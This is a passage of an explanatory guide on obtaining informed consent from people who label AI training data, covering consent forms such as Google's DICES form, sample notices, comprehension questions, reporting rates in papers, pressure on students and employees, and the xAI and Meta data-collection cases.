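| What a rater might ask | Google's form for DICES | LOKI's terms, as described in the paper |
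|---|---|---|
| What are my labels for? | Developing and testing Google's current and future technologies, analysing language, improving inclusivity, and contacting you about similar projects | Research papers, conference presentations and other scholarly activities |
| Will they train a model? | Not stated, though "developing" and "improving" would cover it | Not stated |
| Will a company use them? | Yes, for products and services | Not stated |
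| Will anyone publish them? | Google may publish them without identifying details | Publications may cite the work; nothing on releasing the labels |
| Who can see who I am? | People at Google, and affiliates and contractors who need to | Not stated |
| Can I stop? | Yes, at any time during the study, without penalty | Yes, at any time, without penalty |
| Can I have my labels deleted? | Only if they contain or are linked to personal information | Not stated |
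| Could the material upset me? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can I talk about it? | No, for five years | Annotators should report concerns |

Google's form is informative despite its legal style. A rater who reads it learns which company wants the labels, that they concern language models, that they may be used in products, and that the public may be able to download them. Many of the data workers who spoke to journalists and unions knew none of this.

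However, the list of purposes is so wide that it conceals the actual one. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES largely to measure how judgements of safety differ by gender, age and ethnic group, so they were studying the raters too. The closest phrase in the form is "inclusivity", given as a research topic, and the survey that collected the demographic details explains only that Google wants to understand who contributed. A rater could read both documents without realising that researchers would compare her answers with those of people from other ethnic groups.

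In the same survey, raters read that Google would receive their responses "only" in the aggregate, and that the responses might also appear in a publication or data release. Many people would take this to mean that outsiders would see only totals. But each row of the published dataset gives one rater's judgement and that person's gender, ethnic group and age group. Raters could have suspected this from the survey's next sentence, which explained that an ID would link these answers to their labels, but the word "aggregate" suggested otherwise.

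Aroyo and colleagues write that the consent form warned raters about offensive content, but the form printed in their appendix has no such warning. Raters may have seen one elsewhere, such as in the screening form that described their payment. Still, a team should put the warning in the document that people sign, if only so it can later show that it gave one.

The secrecy clause covers the agreement itself, so raters promise not to share the form with anyone. Read literally, this stops someone from showing it to a friend and asking whether to sign. The Common Rule requires investigators to give people a chance to discuss the information and think about it. Google's researchers later published the whole form, which suggests that it contained little confidential information.

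LOKI's terms have a different weakness, which is that they contain a lot about ethics but very little about data. Annotators acknowledge AI's wider effects on society, agree to reflect on bias and fairness, and commit to high ethical standards. They also learn that some of the material may come from AI models, which is useful, but the only uses of their labels they learn about are academic. One of the researchers is affiliated with the AI company SenseTime, and the team released the dataset to people who request it, but the terms that Ye and colleagues describe contain nothing about either.

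The annotators also promised to stay objective despite knowing that the content might be artificial. This promise could affect the labels, since someone who worries about being unfair to the machine may let a doubtful case pass. The effect is probably small in LOKI, where people were looking for visible faults, but it could be larger in a task where people choose the answer they prefer.

A British form dated 1 July 2025 takes the opposite approach to Google's. It comes from the consumer organisation Which? and covers its *Consumer Experiences Online Community*, a study that isn't about AI. Which? promises to use interview recordings only for that project and not to share them outside the organisation. It will delete the recordings after processing them, files containing names when the project ends, and anonymised data within two years. It asks for other permissions, such as permission to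 contact people again, in separate yes-or-no questions.

Participants can understand exactly what they are agreeing to, but Which? can make these promises only because it plans to do little with the data. A laboratory that hopes to publish its labels would be unwise to copy the promises, and would find the separate questions more useful. Google also separates some permissions, with one line for identifying information and another for sensitive details such as race and health, but it covers testing, product development and publication in a single agreement. Someone willing to help test a chatbot but not to appear in a public dataset has to accept both or decline to take part.

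### A notice for the invented laboratory

The laboratory could show its online workers this text before they start:

> [Company] will use your choices to test its chatbot and to train the next version. We also plan to publish the choices, and other people may train their own systems on them. In this research study, you will compare 30 pairs of chatbot answers, which takes about 30 minutes and pays [amount]. We don't expect any of the answers to be upsetting. We may compare how students and online workers choose. Taking part is voluntary. You can stop at any time, and we will pay you for the time you have spent. We will store your choices under a random code. Two of our researchers can match the code to your platform ID, which we will not publish. You can ask us to remove your choices until [date]. We will then delete the link to your ID and begin training, and we won't be able to find your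 choices again. You can send questions or complaints to [name and email] or to the ethics board at [email].

The notice is 160 words long and takes less than a minute to read. Two buttons of the same size appear below it, "I agree to take part" and "I do not agree", with neither selected in advance.

The notice doesn't mention that one answer in each pair expresses more uncertainty, because disclosing this would reveal what the laboratory is measuring and is unlikely to make anyone refuse to take part. The instructions can say that raters will learn at the end which version of the chatbot wrote each answer.

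Raters who will also record spoken explanations need another paragraph and a separate pair of buttons, so that they can compare answers without being recorded. The students and staff need a sentence about their grades and jobs. If the professor's university has to approve the study, its board may want some standard wording, which the laboratory should add at the end so that the opening stays the same.

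### Three weak sentences and their repairs

> We will use your data for research purposes and to improve our products and services.

This is probably true of almost any company that collects data, so it is uninformative. A rater can't tell whether she is helping to train a chatbot or to choose the colour of a button. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. Google's form gives four purposes, but one contains "including but not limited to", so a rater can't rule anything out.

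The fix is to name the AI system and what will be done with it, as in "[Company] will use your choices to test its chatbot and to train the next version." The undated *Research Informed Consent Form* for a study called "Dynamic Adjustment of Human Reliance on AI Advice" is similarly concrete. It opens by stating that the study's purpose is to understand how people make decisions when an AI system gives them advice. That is specific enough for a study of the participants themselves, but a team that also wanted to train a model on their decisions would need to add a sentence saying so.

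A team that hasn't decided how it will use the data can write, "We have not decided whether to train a chatbot on your choices. If we want to, we will message you first and give you two weeks to remove them." To keep this promise, the team has to store the link between the data and platform IDs for longer. Prolific allows researchers to send messages that relate directly to a study, so a team on that platform could keep the promise.

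> Your answers are completely anonymous.

A team that stores labels next to platform IDs can't truthfully promise raters anonymity. Prolific warns researchers that the information it supplies is *pseudonymised*, meaning that an ID has replaced the name but the data still belongs to an identifiable person. Yet in its consent checklist, Prolific asks researchers to explain how they will maintain "the anonymity of responses", and a researcher who repeated that phrase could make a false promise. The University of Florida suggests warning Mechanical Turk workers that others can link their work to their public profile page. York University tells its researchers not to guarantee complete anonymity or confidentiality in any online study, because a third party might intercept the data.

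Even without IDs, a few personal details can narrow down who a rater is. The smaller DICES set has 104 raters after the researchers removed careless ones. It sorts them into two genders, three age groups and five ethnic categories, which makes 30 combinations with an average of about 3.5 people in each. If you know that a colleague took part, and you know her ethnicity and rough age, you might have only three or four candidates. Each of them gave opinions on 350 conversations, many about racial and political topics. You couldn't be sure which opinions were hers, but it would be odd to call the data "completely anonymous".

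The revised version describes what the team will do instead of promising a result: "We will store your choices under a random code. Two of our researchers can match the code to your platform ID. We will not publish the ID." If the laboratory also decides to publish ages or written comments, it should add: "Someone who knows you might be able to recognise you from your age group and comments."

> Your careful choices will help us build a more honest chatbot that admits when it isn't sure.

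This sentence is friendly and may accurately describe what the laboratory hopes for. But it also reveals which answer to pick, since one answer in each pair expresses more uncertainty. If raters choose that answer because of the notice, the laboratory could mistake their choices for evidence about clear explanations.

The notice "We will use your choices to train a chatbot" discloses the same use without praising any particular answer. A team can test its wording by showing the notice to a few people who don't know the project and asking which answers the researchers want. If most of them guess correctly, the notice needs revising.

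Enthusiastic wording can also steer people into taking part. "Join thousands of people shaping the future of AI" gives only a reason to agree, but the Common Rule requires the key information to help people understand the reasons for and against taking part.

### Layers and comprehension questions

The notice above leaves out details that raters covered by the GDPR are entitled to and should be able to find, such as the legal basis for processing their data and how to complain to a regulator. Other raters may want to know what the platform records while they work. Putting all of this before the first question would make raters scroll through several screens.

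A *layered* notice puts the most important facts on the first screen and the rest behind a link. Layering is sensible because few people read long notices, but it also makes it easy to hide things. A fact belongs on the first screen if a reasonable person might refuse to take part because of it. The plan to publish therefore belongs there, while the name of the laboratory's data protection officer can go behind the link.

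The laboratory should repeat some facts when raters need them. A rater who agreed to a recording half an hour ago may have forgotten about it, so she should see the essential point again just before the microphone comes on. The last screen should repeat the removal deadline and include a button that starts the removal process, because people are more likely to use a button than to write an email. Under Google's form, a rater who wanted her data deleted had to write to a general address, use a set subject line and include enough detail, such as the place, date and time, for Google to find it.

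Comprehension questions check whether the first screen worked. The laboratory wants raters to know about training and publication, so the obvious questions are "Will we train a chatbot on your choices?" and "Will we publish your choices?" Unfortunately the answer to both is yes, and a rater who clicks "yes" to everything will pass without having read a word. These versions are harder to pass by accident:

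1. What will we do with your choices? *Test a chatbot only / Train a chatbot only / Test and train a chatbot*
2. Who will be able to see your choices, without your ID? *Only our team / Our team and the platform / Anyone who downloads the dataset*

A rater who guesses has a one in nine chance of getting both questions right on the first attempt. The laboratory should vary the order of the options and avoid trick questions, because it is testing its notice as much as the rater. If a third of raters think that only the team will see their choices, the sentence about publication is probably unclear.

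Asking "Have you understood the information above?", as Prolific requires, isn't enough. People who have misunderstood something usually don't know it, and clicking yes is the quickest way to reach the paid task. The laboratory can keep that question to meet Prolific's requirement and put the two better questions before it.

### How often papers mention consent

A reader of an AI paper usually can't find out what the raters knew. McKee estimated how many papers report consent at all by using a language model to screen 9,556 papers from NeurIPS and AAAI. The model processed each paper in 1,000-character sections and classified whether the researchers had collected new data from people. If so, it checked for ethics review, consent and payment. It found 838 papers with original human data.

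In this set, 43.8% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported consent, compared with 2.6% of the AAAI papers from 2021 to 2023. The combined averages imply that about 535 of the papers were from AAAI, and that about 14 of those mentioned consent.

These counts may be inaccurate because the language model misread some papers. McKee spot-checked its explanations and removed a few papers it had wrongly included, but he calls the analysis exploratory and recommends that later studies add expert review. The counts also miss any consent that teams obtained but didn't report, perhaps because of a strict page limit.

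In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), Hawkins and Mittelstadt searched papers for words such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the matches by hand. They kept only papers whose researchers had collected new data through crowdsourcing. For comparison, they added papers from psychology journals and from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers.

| Where the papers appeared | All crowdsourcing papers that reported consent | Those studying the workers' behaviour |
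|---|---|---|
| ICLR, an AI conference (2018–2022) | 4 of 128 (3%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| NeurIPS (2018–2021) | 12 of 143 (8%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Springer's AI journals (2018–2021) | 30 of 275 (11%) | 22 of 95 (23%) |
| CHI (2022) | 27 of 66 (41%) | 22 of 49 (45%) |
| Springer's psychology journals (2021) | 194 of 268 (72%) | 187 of 254 (74%) |

In the NeurIPS row, ten of the 12 papers that reported consent studied how workers behave. The other two were among 121 papers in which workers mostly labelled data or evaluated models' outputs. NeurIPS papers therefore reported consent about as often as CHI papers when people were the subject of the research, but almost never when people were helping to build or test a system. This fits the distinction that Kaushik and colleagues draw between information about workers and information from them. So consent was reported least often in the papers where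 raters have the most reason to ask about model training.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt found a much lower rate at NeurIPS than McKee did, with a high of 17% in 2021. The two studies cover different years, and McKee also included volunteers and user studies outside the crowdsourcing platforms. The language model may also have counted papers that the human readers would not have. The true figure for NeurIPS is therefore quite uncertain, but neither study suggests that the rate at AI conferences is close to psychology's.

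### What conferences ask authors

Asking authors a direct question seems to change what they report. In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked for the full instructions to participants, the risks with links to any ethics approval, and the estimated hourly wage. According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt, the share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, while the share that reported ethics review barely changed, from 18% to 19%. One likely reason is that the wage question applied to everyone who paid workers, but the question about review included the words "if applicable", so authors who don't think of raters as human subjects could decide it didn't apply to them.

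The checklist's section on crowdsourcing had no question about consent. The version that Aroyo and colleagues completed in 2023 had one in the section on datasets and code, where authors had to state whether they discussed how they obtained consent from the people whose data they used. A team that collected labels but released no dataset could easily miss that question.

NeurIPS has since revised the questions. In its 2025 checklist, it asked for instructions, screenshots and pay, and whether authors had described the risks, disclosed them to participants and obtained any ethics approval they needed. The Association for Computational Linguistics comes closest to the right question, because it has asked authors whether and how they obtained consent, for example whether the instructions explained to crowdworkers how the data would be used. Both organisations revise their wording, so authors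 should use the checklist for the year they submit.

ICLR's code of ethics, introduced in 2021, lists annotators as an example of human subjects and asks authors to assess and report whether they need ethical approval. But Hawkins and Mittelstadt note that it doesn't require authors to report consent or payment, and few have done so.

A ticked box can also be misleading. The DICES researchers answered yes to the question about hourly wages and referred readers to their section on data collection, which doesn't give a wage. They also answered yes to the question about risks and ethics approval, explaining that Google had reviewed the study internally "for safety". The review may have been careful, but readers can't tell who did it or what they looked at. The researchers deserve credit for printing their whole consent form, because otherwise nobody outside Google could have compared it with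 the dataset.

### What to publish

The most useful thing a team can publish is the exact text of the notice, with a screenshot of how it looked. The statement "Participants gave informed consent" could describe anything from the model notice above to a pre-ticked box. McKee recommends that authors also report whether participants knew the study's purpose, including its connection to AI research, and whether any problems arose in informing them. He also asks for the name of the ethics board, the outcome of its review and the reference number.

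A labelling study should report how many people saw the notice, refused to take part, failed the comprehension questions and later removed their labels, because each of these can change who is left in the dataset. If raters saw different notices, the published data should show which version each rater saw, so that others can study the effect of disclosure without running a new experiment.

The invented laboratory might write:

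> Before starting, all raters read a notice saying that we would test and train a chatbot on their choices and publish those choices (full text and screenshots in the appendix). They then answered two questions about the notice. Of the [number] people who saw it, [number] declined and [number] did not pass the two-question check. A random half of the online workers also saw a reminder beside each pair that we would train a chatbot on their choices. [Number] raters removed their choices before the deadline of [date]. [Ethics board] reviewed the study and [outcome] (reference [number]).

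Researchers should publish the notice with the dataset as well as in the paper, since many people will download the labels without reading the paper. Someone who wants to use the labels years later to build a hiring tool can then see what the raters agreed to, and that they weren't told about this use.

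## Recruiting students and staff as raters

An online worker who dislikes a notice can close the page, and the laboratory will never learn her name. Students who get the same notice from their professor may worry about their grades, and employees who get it from their manager may worry about their next pay rise, so they may feel unable to refuse even if they fully understand the notice.

According to ACRP's *Consent Process Best Practices for Special Populations to Reduce Perceived Pressure* (2021), guidance from an association of clinical researchers, college students may be vulnerable when their own professor recruits them, but not when the research has nothing to do with their education. The invented laboratory could avoid much of this problem by recruiting students its professor doesn't teach, but it can't do the same with staff, because they all work for the organisation that wants the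 labels.

### Coercion and undue influence

The Belmont Report defines *coercion* as an open threat of harm made to get someone to comply. *Undue influence* is the offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate, or improper reward", or some other improper approach, for the same purpose. *The Many Faces of "Coercion" and "Undue Influence"*, from the commercial ethics board Advarra, points out that US regulators use very similar definitions.

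A professor who takes five marks off anyone who refuses to label is coercing the class, and one who promises a glowing reference to everyone who helps is exerting undue influence. Most real requests are milder, but a student who needs a reference next month may read both a threat and a reward into "I'd be grateful for your help."

Wenzhou-Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* (2024) explains why the milder requests are harder to deal with. Coercion tends to be overt, so an ethics board can spot it. But employees are likely to see their employer as an authority they must defer to, which puts their free choice in question even if the pressure is only perceived. A sincere promise that refusing has no consequences is of limited help, because employees can't check it. It is safer to ensure that the person with power over them never finds out who refused.

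Pay can also be an undue influence, though it is difficult to say when. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2013) acknowledged that it is hard to set a reasonable payment for risk, and that many people wouldn't join a risky study without payment. Comparing two explanations of photosynthesis carries hardly any risk, so an ordinary hourly rate is unlikely to impair anyone's judgement. A large sum for permanent rights to use a student's face would be more worrying, because she might accept it without thinking much about the rights being permanent.

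### Rules for recruiting students

Under the Common Rule, investigators may seek consent only in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. Iowa State University's *Vulnerable Populations* (2023) lists two more duties from the same regulation. The IRB must check that researchers select people fairly, and researchers must add safeguards for anyone vulnerable to pressure. The federal rules contain specific protections for prisoners, pregnant women and children, as Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2023) notes, but students and employees get only these general duties, so universities have had to work out the details.

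OHRP recommends that universities make clear to students and faculty that taking part in research is voluntary. Researchers may offer a reasonable amount of extra credit, but they must then tell students about non-research ways to earn it that take comparable time and effort. Commonwealth University's *IRB FAQs* and Endicott College's *Research with Students in General* both reproduce these recommendations.

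Standard 8.04 of the APA ethics code also requires psychologists to protect students and subordinates from adverse consequences of declining to participate or withdrawing. When participation is a course requirement or earns extra credit, students must have a choice of equitable alternatives. A computer scientist's university may well have a similar rule.

People who decline to take part need a real alternative, and University of Virginia's *Students and Employees* calls for "genuinely equivalent" ones for both employees and student participant pools. If students can earn a mark either by comparing chatbot answers for 30 minutes or by writing a 2,000-word essay, the essay is a penalty for refusing. For AI data, the alternative also has to respect the likely objection, so writing prompts for a chatbot isn't a suitable alternative for someone who doesn't want to train it.

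Ohio University's *University Students as Research Subjects* says researchers should recruit through a general announcement that clearly describes the project, and instructors shouldn't single out students because of what they know about them. When the students are in the instructor's current class, another member of the team should handle consent, including any questions. Recruiting this way can be inconvenient for a professor who wants particular students, but she can still list a skill she needs, such as speaking Somali, in the announcement and wait for volunteers.

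### When labelling is homework

A teacher can also set labelling as coursework. If students label a few dozen images to learn how training data is made, and the teacher then throws the labels away, the exercise is ordinary teaching and needs no more consent than an essay does. But a professor who needs 5,000 labels for her own paper is using the course to get free labour if the class learns nothing after the first fifty. She should hire raters and let students apply like anyone else.

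Many assignments both teach students and produce data. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose stated goals were to teach students how human judgement affects a model and to generate training data. Students at Fontys University of Applied Sciences in the Netherlands and the IT University of Copenhagen looked at photographs of skin lesions and recorded whether each showed no hair, some or a lot. Hair matters because it can lead a model to misclassify a lesion. The students worked in groups of up to five, and everyone in a group labelled the same set of at least 100 images so that they could compare their answers.

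The labelling was compulsory at both universities, but a survey about the experience, which 43 students completed, was voluntary. The researchers explained the survey's purpose, collected the answers anonymously and made sure that taking part did not affect grades.

These safeguards are sensible, but they protect the survey, which is the students' smaller contribution. A survey takes a few minutes, while labelling 100 images takes much longer and produces labels that a research team can use. The researchers don't describe giving students a separate choice about whether their labels could be used for training. This is probably because the survey was about the students and the labels were about lesions, so the team had less reason under research ethics to ask about the labels.

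Raumanns and colleagues write that a small subset of students reported discomfort, but their table shows that about 47% agreed at least mildly that the images had caused them discomfort or distress. Discomfort was also the most common answer when the survey asked what students had enjoyed least. Students on a compulsory course can't read a warning and go elsewhere as adult volunteers can, so the teacher should offer another set of images with an equally ambiguous feature to judge.

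The second most common complaint was repetition, and the researchers suggest lowering the minimum from 100 images to 50. If 50 images are enough to teach the lesson, any extra images the teacher assigns are mainly for the dataset, and she should make them optional.

How a teacher asks also seems to matter. Researchers asked the current Fontys students to do the survey during class and emailed the previous year's students, and 30 people responded. In Copenhagen they put up flyers, and 13 responded. The paper analyses labels from nine groups of at most four students at Fontys and 14 groups of five in Copenhagen. This suggests that a far larger share of the Dutch students took the survey, although the survey and the groups may not have covered exactly the same people. Filling in a form in class may be more convenient, but it is also harder to leave it blank with the teacher in the room.

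Compulsory labelling can affect the data as well. Average agreement within groups was 0.62 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nevertheless, about 69% of the students thought their group's labels were consistent, and many wanted clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement. The Fontys students calculated their own group's kappa as part of the assignment, so a student who thought a low score looked careless had a reason to match her friends' labels, though the study doesn't show that anyone did this. The researchers also want to examine what happens when students get a language model to do the labelling, which is probably tempting when the task is dull and compulsory.

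When a course exercise serves both teaching and research, a fair arrangement is to require the exercise but ask separately for permission to use the labels. The teacher grades the students' reasoning and publishes the grades, and only then does a colleague ask whether the research team may train a model on the labels. Students who decline have still completed the coursework, and the team loses only a small amount of data.

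### Graduate students who label for their supervisor

According to McKee, researchers in the early days of machine learning often labelled the data themselves, sometimes with help from students and professional annotators. A small team may still recruit its doctoral students when the task is too specialised for an online platform.

A doctoral student is more vulnerable to pressure than an undergraduate because she may depend on the same professor for several years, for funding, references and approval of her thesis. An undergraduate needs one grade from a professor she may never see again. Iowa State University discusses students and employees together as subordinates, and Northeastern University includes student employees in its definition of an employee. A student who works as a paid research assistant therefore needs protection both as a student and as an employee.

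Authorship affects the need for consent if it reflects a real share in the research. A student who helped choose the question, knows what the labels are for and can argue about the conclusions is much like a researcher labelling her own data, and it would be odd to ask for her informed consent to her own project. If her supervisor offers her a place on the paper in return for 5,000 labels and she has no say in the research, authorship is just a form of compensation. It could also be an undue influence, because few students early in their careers can easily turn down a publication.

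Paying students makes the work fairer, but not easier to refuse, because the supervisor usually controls the contract too. It would help to agree on the number of hours before the student joins the project, and to name someone outside the team who can release her from the labelling. The paper should disclose that the raters were the supervisor's students or co-authors. They still know the hypothesis even if they are paid or credited as authors, and a co-author has an interest in how the results turn out.

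### Why European regulators doubt employees' consent

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board doubted that employees can give such consent to their employers. An employee who fears the consequences of refusing may agree to requests she would refuse from a stranger. The board concluded that consent cannot and should not be the legal basis for most data processing at work.

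The board did allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film in part of an office, and the employer asks everyone who sits there for consent. Those who don't want to appear move to equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends. The employees' consent can be valid because they lose nothing by refusing. An AI team could do the same by offering an ordinary task of equal length to anyone who declines.

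Otherwise, employers tend to rely on what the employment contract requires or on their legitimate interests, and some countries also have specific rules or collective agreements for data at work. A contract can plausibly cover the labels of someone whose job is labelling. A company that wants to record everybody will find it hard to meet the necessity test for legitimate interests. If 200 paid volunteers could supply enough examples of people using dropdown menus, the company would have trouble explaining why it needed to record the screens of its whole workforce.

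Changing the legal basis doesn't make the practice voluntary, but a company that relies on legitimate interests can still give its staff a real choice.

### Faces and voices at xAI

In April 2025 a lawyer for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a meeting of its "AI tutors" that the company wanted to collect their faces and voices. Tutors do work such as rating chatbot answers. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* relays the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Before the meeting, the company had asked the tutors to sign a form giving it a perpetual, worldwide licence to use their likeness without further payment and to license it to others. At the meeting, nobody made clear whether they could refuse. A week later they received a note describing such data as "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission".

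The tutors did learn the recordings' general purpose, which was to make animated characters seem more human in conversation. About three months later, xAI launched Ani, an anime-style companion that users can put in lingerie and prompt for sexually explicit remarks. Some tutors who had supplied data were reportedly put off by how sexualised the character was. Asked for comment, an xAI spokesperson replied "Legacy Media Lies", which doesn't address the details.

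If the account is accurate, a fuller notice would have solved only part of the problem. A reasonable person would want to know that her gestures might be used in an explicit chatbot, and xAI could have warned tutors of this even if it had not yet settled on the character. But a tutor who knew this in April would still have faced the same job requirement. The licence also outlasts the job, so resigning the next day would have kept only her future recordings out of the system, not those she had already made.

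### Keystrokes at Meta

A year later, Meta announced that it would install software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as examples of ordinary computer use for training AI agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, cites Reuters' account of a memo telling staff that they could help simply by doing their daily work. Meta told Fortune that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only for AI training.

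This disclosure was fairly specific and came before most of the objections. Employees knew who wanted the data, what kind of system it would train and roughly what the software would record, but they couldn't refuse. When one of them asked whether they could opt out, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, answered that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He advised people with concerns not to check personal email on their work computers, because the software could record Gmail. When asked whether the programme had been through a privacy review, he replied that it had passed "the usual kind".

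Meta also told staff that it wouldn't use the data in performance reviews. It made this promise, which may have been sincere, in the same week that it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Platformer attributes the software's absence in Europe to privacy law and stronger worker protections. That explanation fits the regulators' doubts about consent, though no European authority had ruled on the programme.

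An analysis on the site of RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, argued that employers have more power but that workers can push back by using their rights together. Collective pressure had some effect at Meta. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and a memo told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), which drew on a BBC report. Staff can pause the recording before opening a bank statement, but a pause is less useful when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about her illness, and she may not know that it is being recorded.

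On 18 June, an employee discovered that other staff could see the collected data, and Meta's first repair failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. Meta then suspended the programme. The exposed material included private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. It had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

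### The engineers whom Meta reassigned

Meta also moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote difficult coding problems for its models. According to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), which draws on reports in Business Insider, Wired and TechCrunch, they had to choose in May between joining the unit and leaving the company. Most learned of the move in a surprise email. Six weeks later, Meta promised in a memo to "defer to each individual's choice". A spokesperson presented the change as giving employees more flexibility, and Bosworth admitted that the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit to its members.

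An ultimatum to "join or leave" would be coercion in a research study, by the Belmont Report's definition. But employers are generally allowed to change what people work on, and writing a coding problem is skilled work that reveals little about the writer. The engineers' complaint was mainly about their jobs, so employment law and bargaining suit it better than an ethics board does. Recordings of keystrokes, faces and voices, by contrast, are information about the employee, and may include what she does between tasks. An employer that wants these recordings should ask for volunteers, even where the law would let it make the recordings compulsory.

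The distinction also applies to ordinary labelling. A company can reasonably assign a researcher to compare chatbot answers for an hour, as long as it explains why. It needs her separate, voluntary agreement if it also wants to record her voice, study how she chooses or publish labels that colleagues might recognise as hers.

### What insiders know

Recruiting insiders affects the labels too. Staff at the invented laboratory may recognise the new chatbot by its style, such as its short paragraphs, even when the screen hides its name. They may know that the team hopes it will express more uncertainty. They might favour it out of loyalty, or judge it harshly because they have spent six months looking at its faults. Students on an AI course may also guess the hypothesis, and some will want to please the professor.

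As with disclosure effects, whether this knowledge is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Staff are well suited to applying the designers' standard, but poorly suited to judging which explanations ordinary people find clear.

Ten insiders among 230 raters can't do much damage if everyone judges the same number of pairs. Suppose staff prefer the new chatbot 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 60% of the time. Staff supply 10/230 of the labels, so they raise the overall result by

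$$\frac{10}{230} \times 30 \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

But a team can easily ask its staff to judge more pairs. If each staff member judges 300 pairs and each other rater judges 30, staff supply 3,000 of the 9,600 labels, or 31%, and raise the result by 9.4 points. Readers told only that the study had 230 raters would not know that staff had this much influence. This is another reason to analyse staff labels separately, and the team should also cap the number of labels per person.

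An organisation can also test whether its staff recognise the chatbot. After the task, it asks each staff member to guess which answer in each pair came from the new version. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. If ten people each judge 30 pairs, about 150 of their 300 guesses should be right by chance. If the guesses were independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than 167 correct guesses. Guesses by the same person aren't fully independent, so a score just above 167 is only weak evidence that staff recognise the chatbot, whereas 240 would be strong evidence.

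Recruiting insiders also makes the refusal rate harder to interpret. If all ten staff members agree to take part, they may be enthusiastic, or they may all have thought it unwise to say no.

### Recruiting the 20 students and 10 staff

Someone with no power over the students or staff should recruit them. For students, this could be a research coordinator at the university who teaches none of them. For staff, an outside recruiter is better than the human resources department, which keeps their personnel files. The recruiter holds the only list of names and gives the laboratory a code for each person. The notice for these two groups therefore lists the recruiter, instead of the two researchers, as the person who can match codes to identities.

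Hiding the list of participants works only if the pool is large enough. If 20 of the 24 students in a professor's class take part, he can assume that any particular student did and be right 83% of the time. He can tell almost nothing about who took part if the coordinator invites 400 students from several departments. A smaller share of the larger pool will also know what the study is meant to show.

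| Step | 20 students | 10 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The coordinator posts a general announcement. The professor doesn't promote the study in class | The recruiter writes to all staff who didn't work on the new version and don't report to the project's leader |
| Alternative | Another 30-minute task at the same pay that has nothing to do with AI, such as checking library records | Another 30-minute task, or their usual work |
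| Pay | The same rate as the online workers, and no course credit | Normal working time, with no bonus and no mention in appraisals |
| Participation list | Only the coordinator has it. Payment records look the same for both tasks | Only the recruiter has it. People can do the task alone at any time within two weeks |
| Use of the choices | A separate question about training and publication | The same separate question |
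| Spoken explanations | Optional, with their own pair of buttons | None, because colleagues would recognise the voices |

Payment records are easy to overlook, but if the university pays only the students who compared chatbot answers, anyone who sees the records can work out who took part. If a professor insists on offering credit instead of money, the coordinator should send the professor one list of everyone who earned it, without showing which task each student did.

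Students and staff answer a separate question about training and publication, while the online workers' notice covers everything with one button. An online worker who objects can choose another study without anyone noticing. A student or employee may feel obliged to take part whatever the notice says, so the separate question lets her privately keep her labels out of training and publication. The recruiter pays her either way. If all 30 people said no, the laboratory would lose 30 of its 230 sets of labels for those purposes, but could still use them to test the chatbot.

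The students' version of the notice needs these extra sentences:

> Your professor will not know whether you took part, and your decision will not affect your grades. [Name], who does not teach you, keeps the only list of names. You can choose a different task for the same pay.

The staff version is similar:

> Your managers will not know whether you took part, and your decision will not affect your job. [Name], who does not work for [company], keeps the only list of names. We will not use your choices to assess your work.

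The laboratory must be able to keep these promises, so it shouldn't let a team leader watch raters at work or announce in a meeting that two more volunteers would be welcome. If the recruiter sends a reminder, it should go to everyone on the original list, including those who have already finished. If only six members of staff agree, the laboratory should make do with six.

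## Recordings, withdrawal and later reuse

The invented laboratory won't record its staff, because colleagues would recognise their voices. It does want spoken explanations from some of its online workers and students. Nobody at the laboratory knows their voices, but a recording can last for decades and be used for purposes unrelated to chatbot answers.

### What a recording gives away

Deleting the worker code can make a click anonymous, but a recording can still identify the speaker after her name is deleted, because friends can recognise her voice and software can match it to other recordings. She also can't replace her voice. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs compare a voice with an American Social Security number, which the government can at least reissue.

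A recording also gives other people the means to imitate a rater's voice. In March 2024 OpenAI described a system that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample, and a rater who explains 30 choices aloud supplies many times that much. Someone could use the copied voice to phone her mother and ask for money. Her labels might help someone predict which chatbot answers she likes, but they don't make this kind of impersonation possible.

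Microphones and cameras also pick up bystanders. A rater who compares answers at home contributes only her own choices, but if she explains them aloud, the recording may include her children talking in the next room.

The team may also not know how a recording could be used later. Speech recordings stay useful, and advances in AI create new uses for them, whereas a preference between two chatbot answers loses most of its value once newer chatbots replace the ones that wrote the answers.

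### Biometric data under the GDPR and Illinois law

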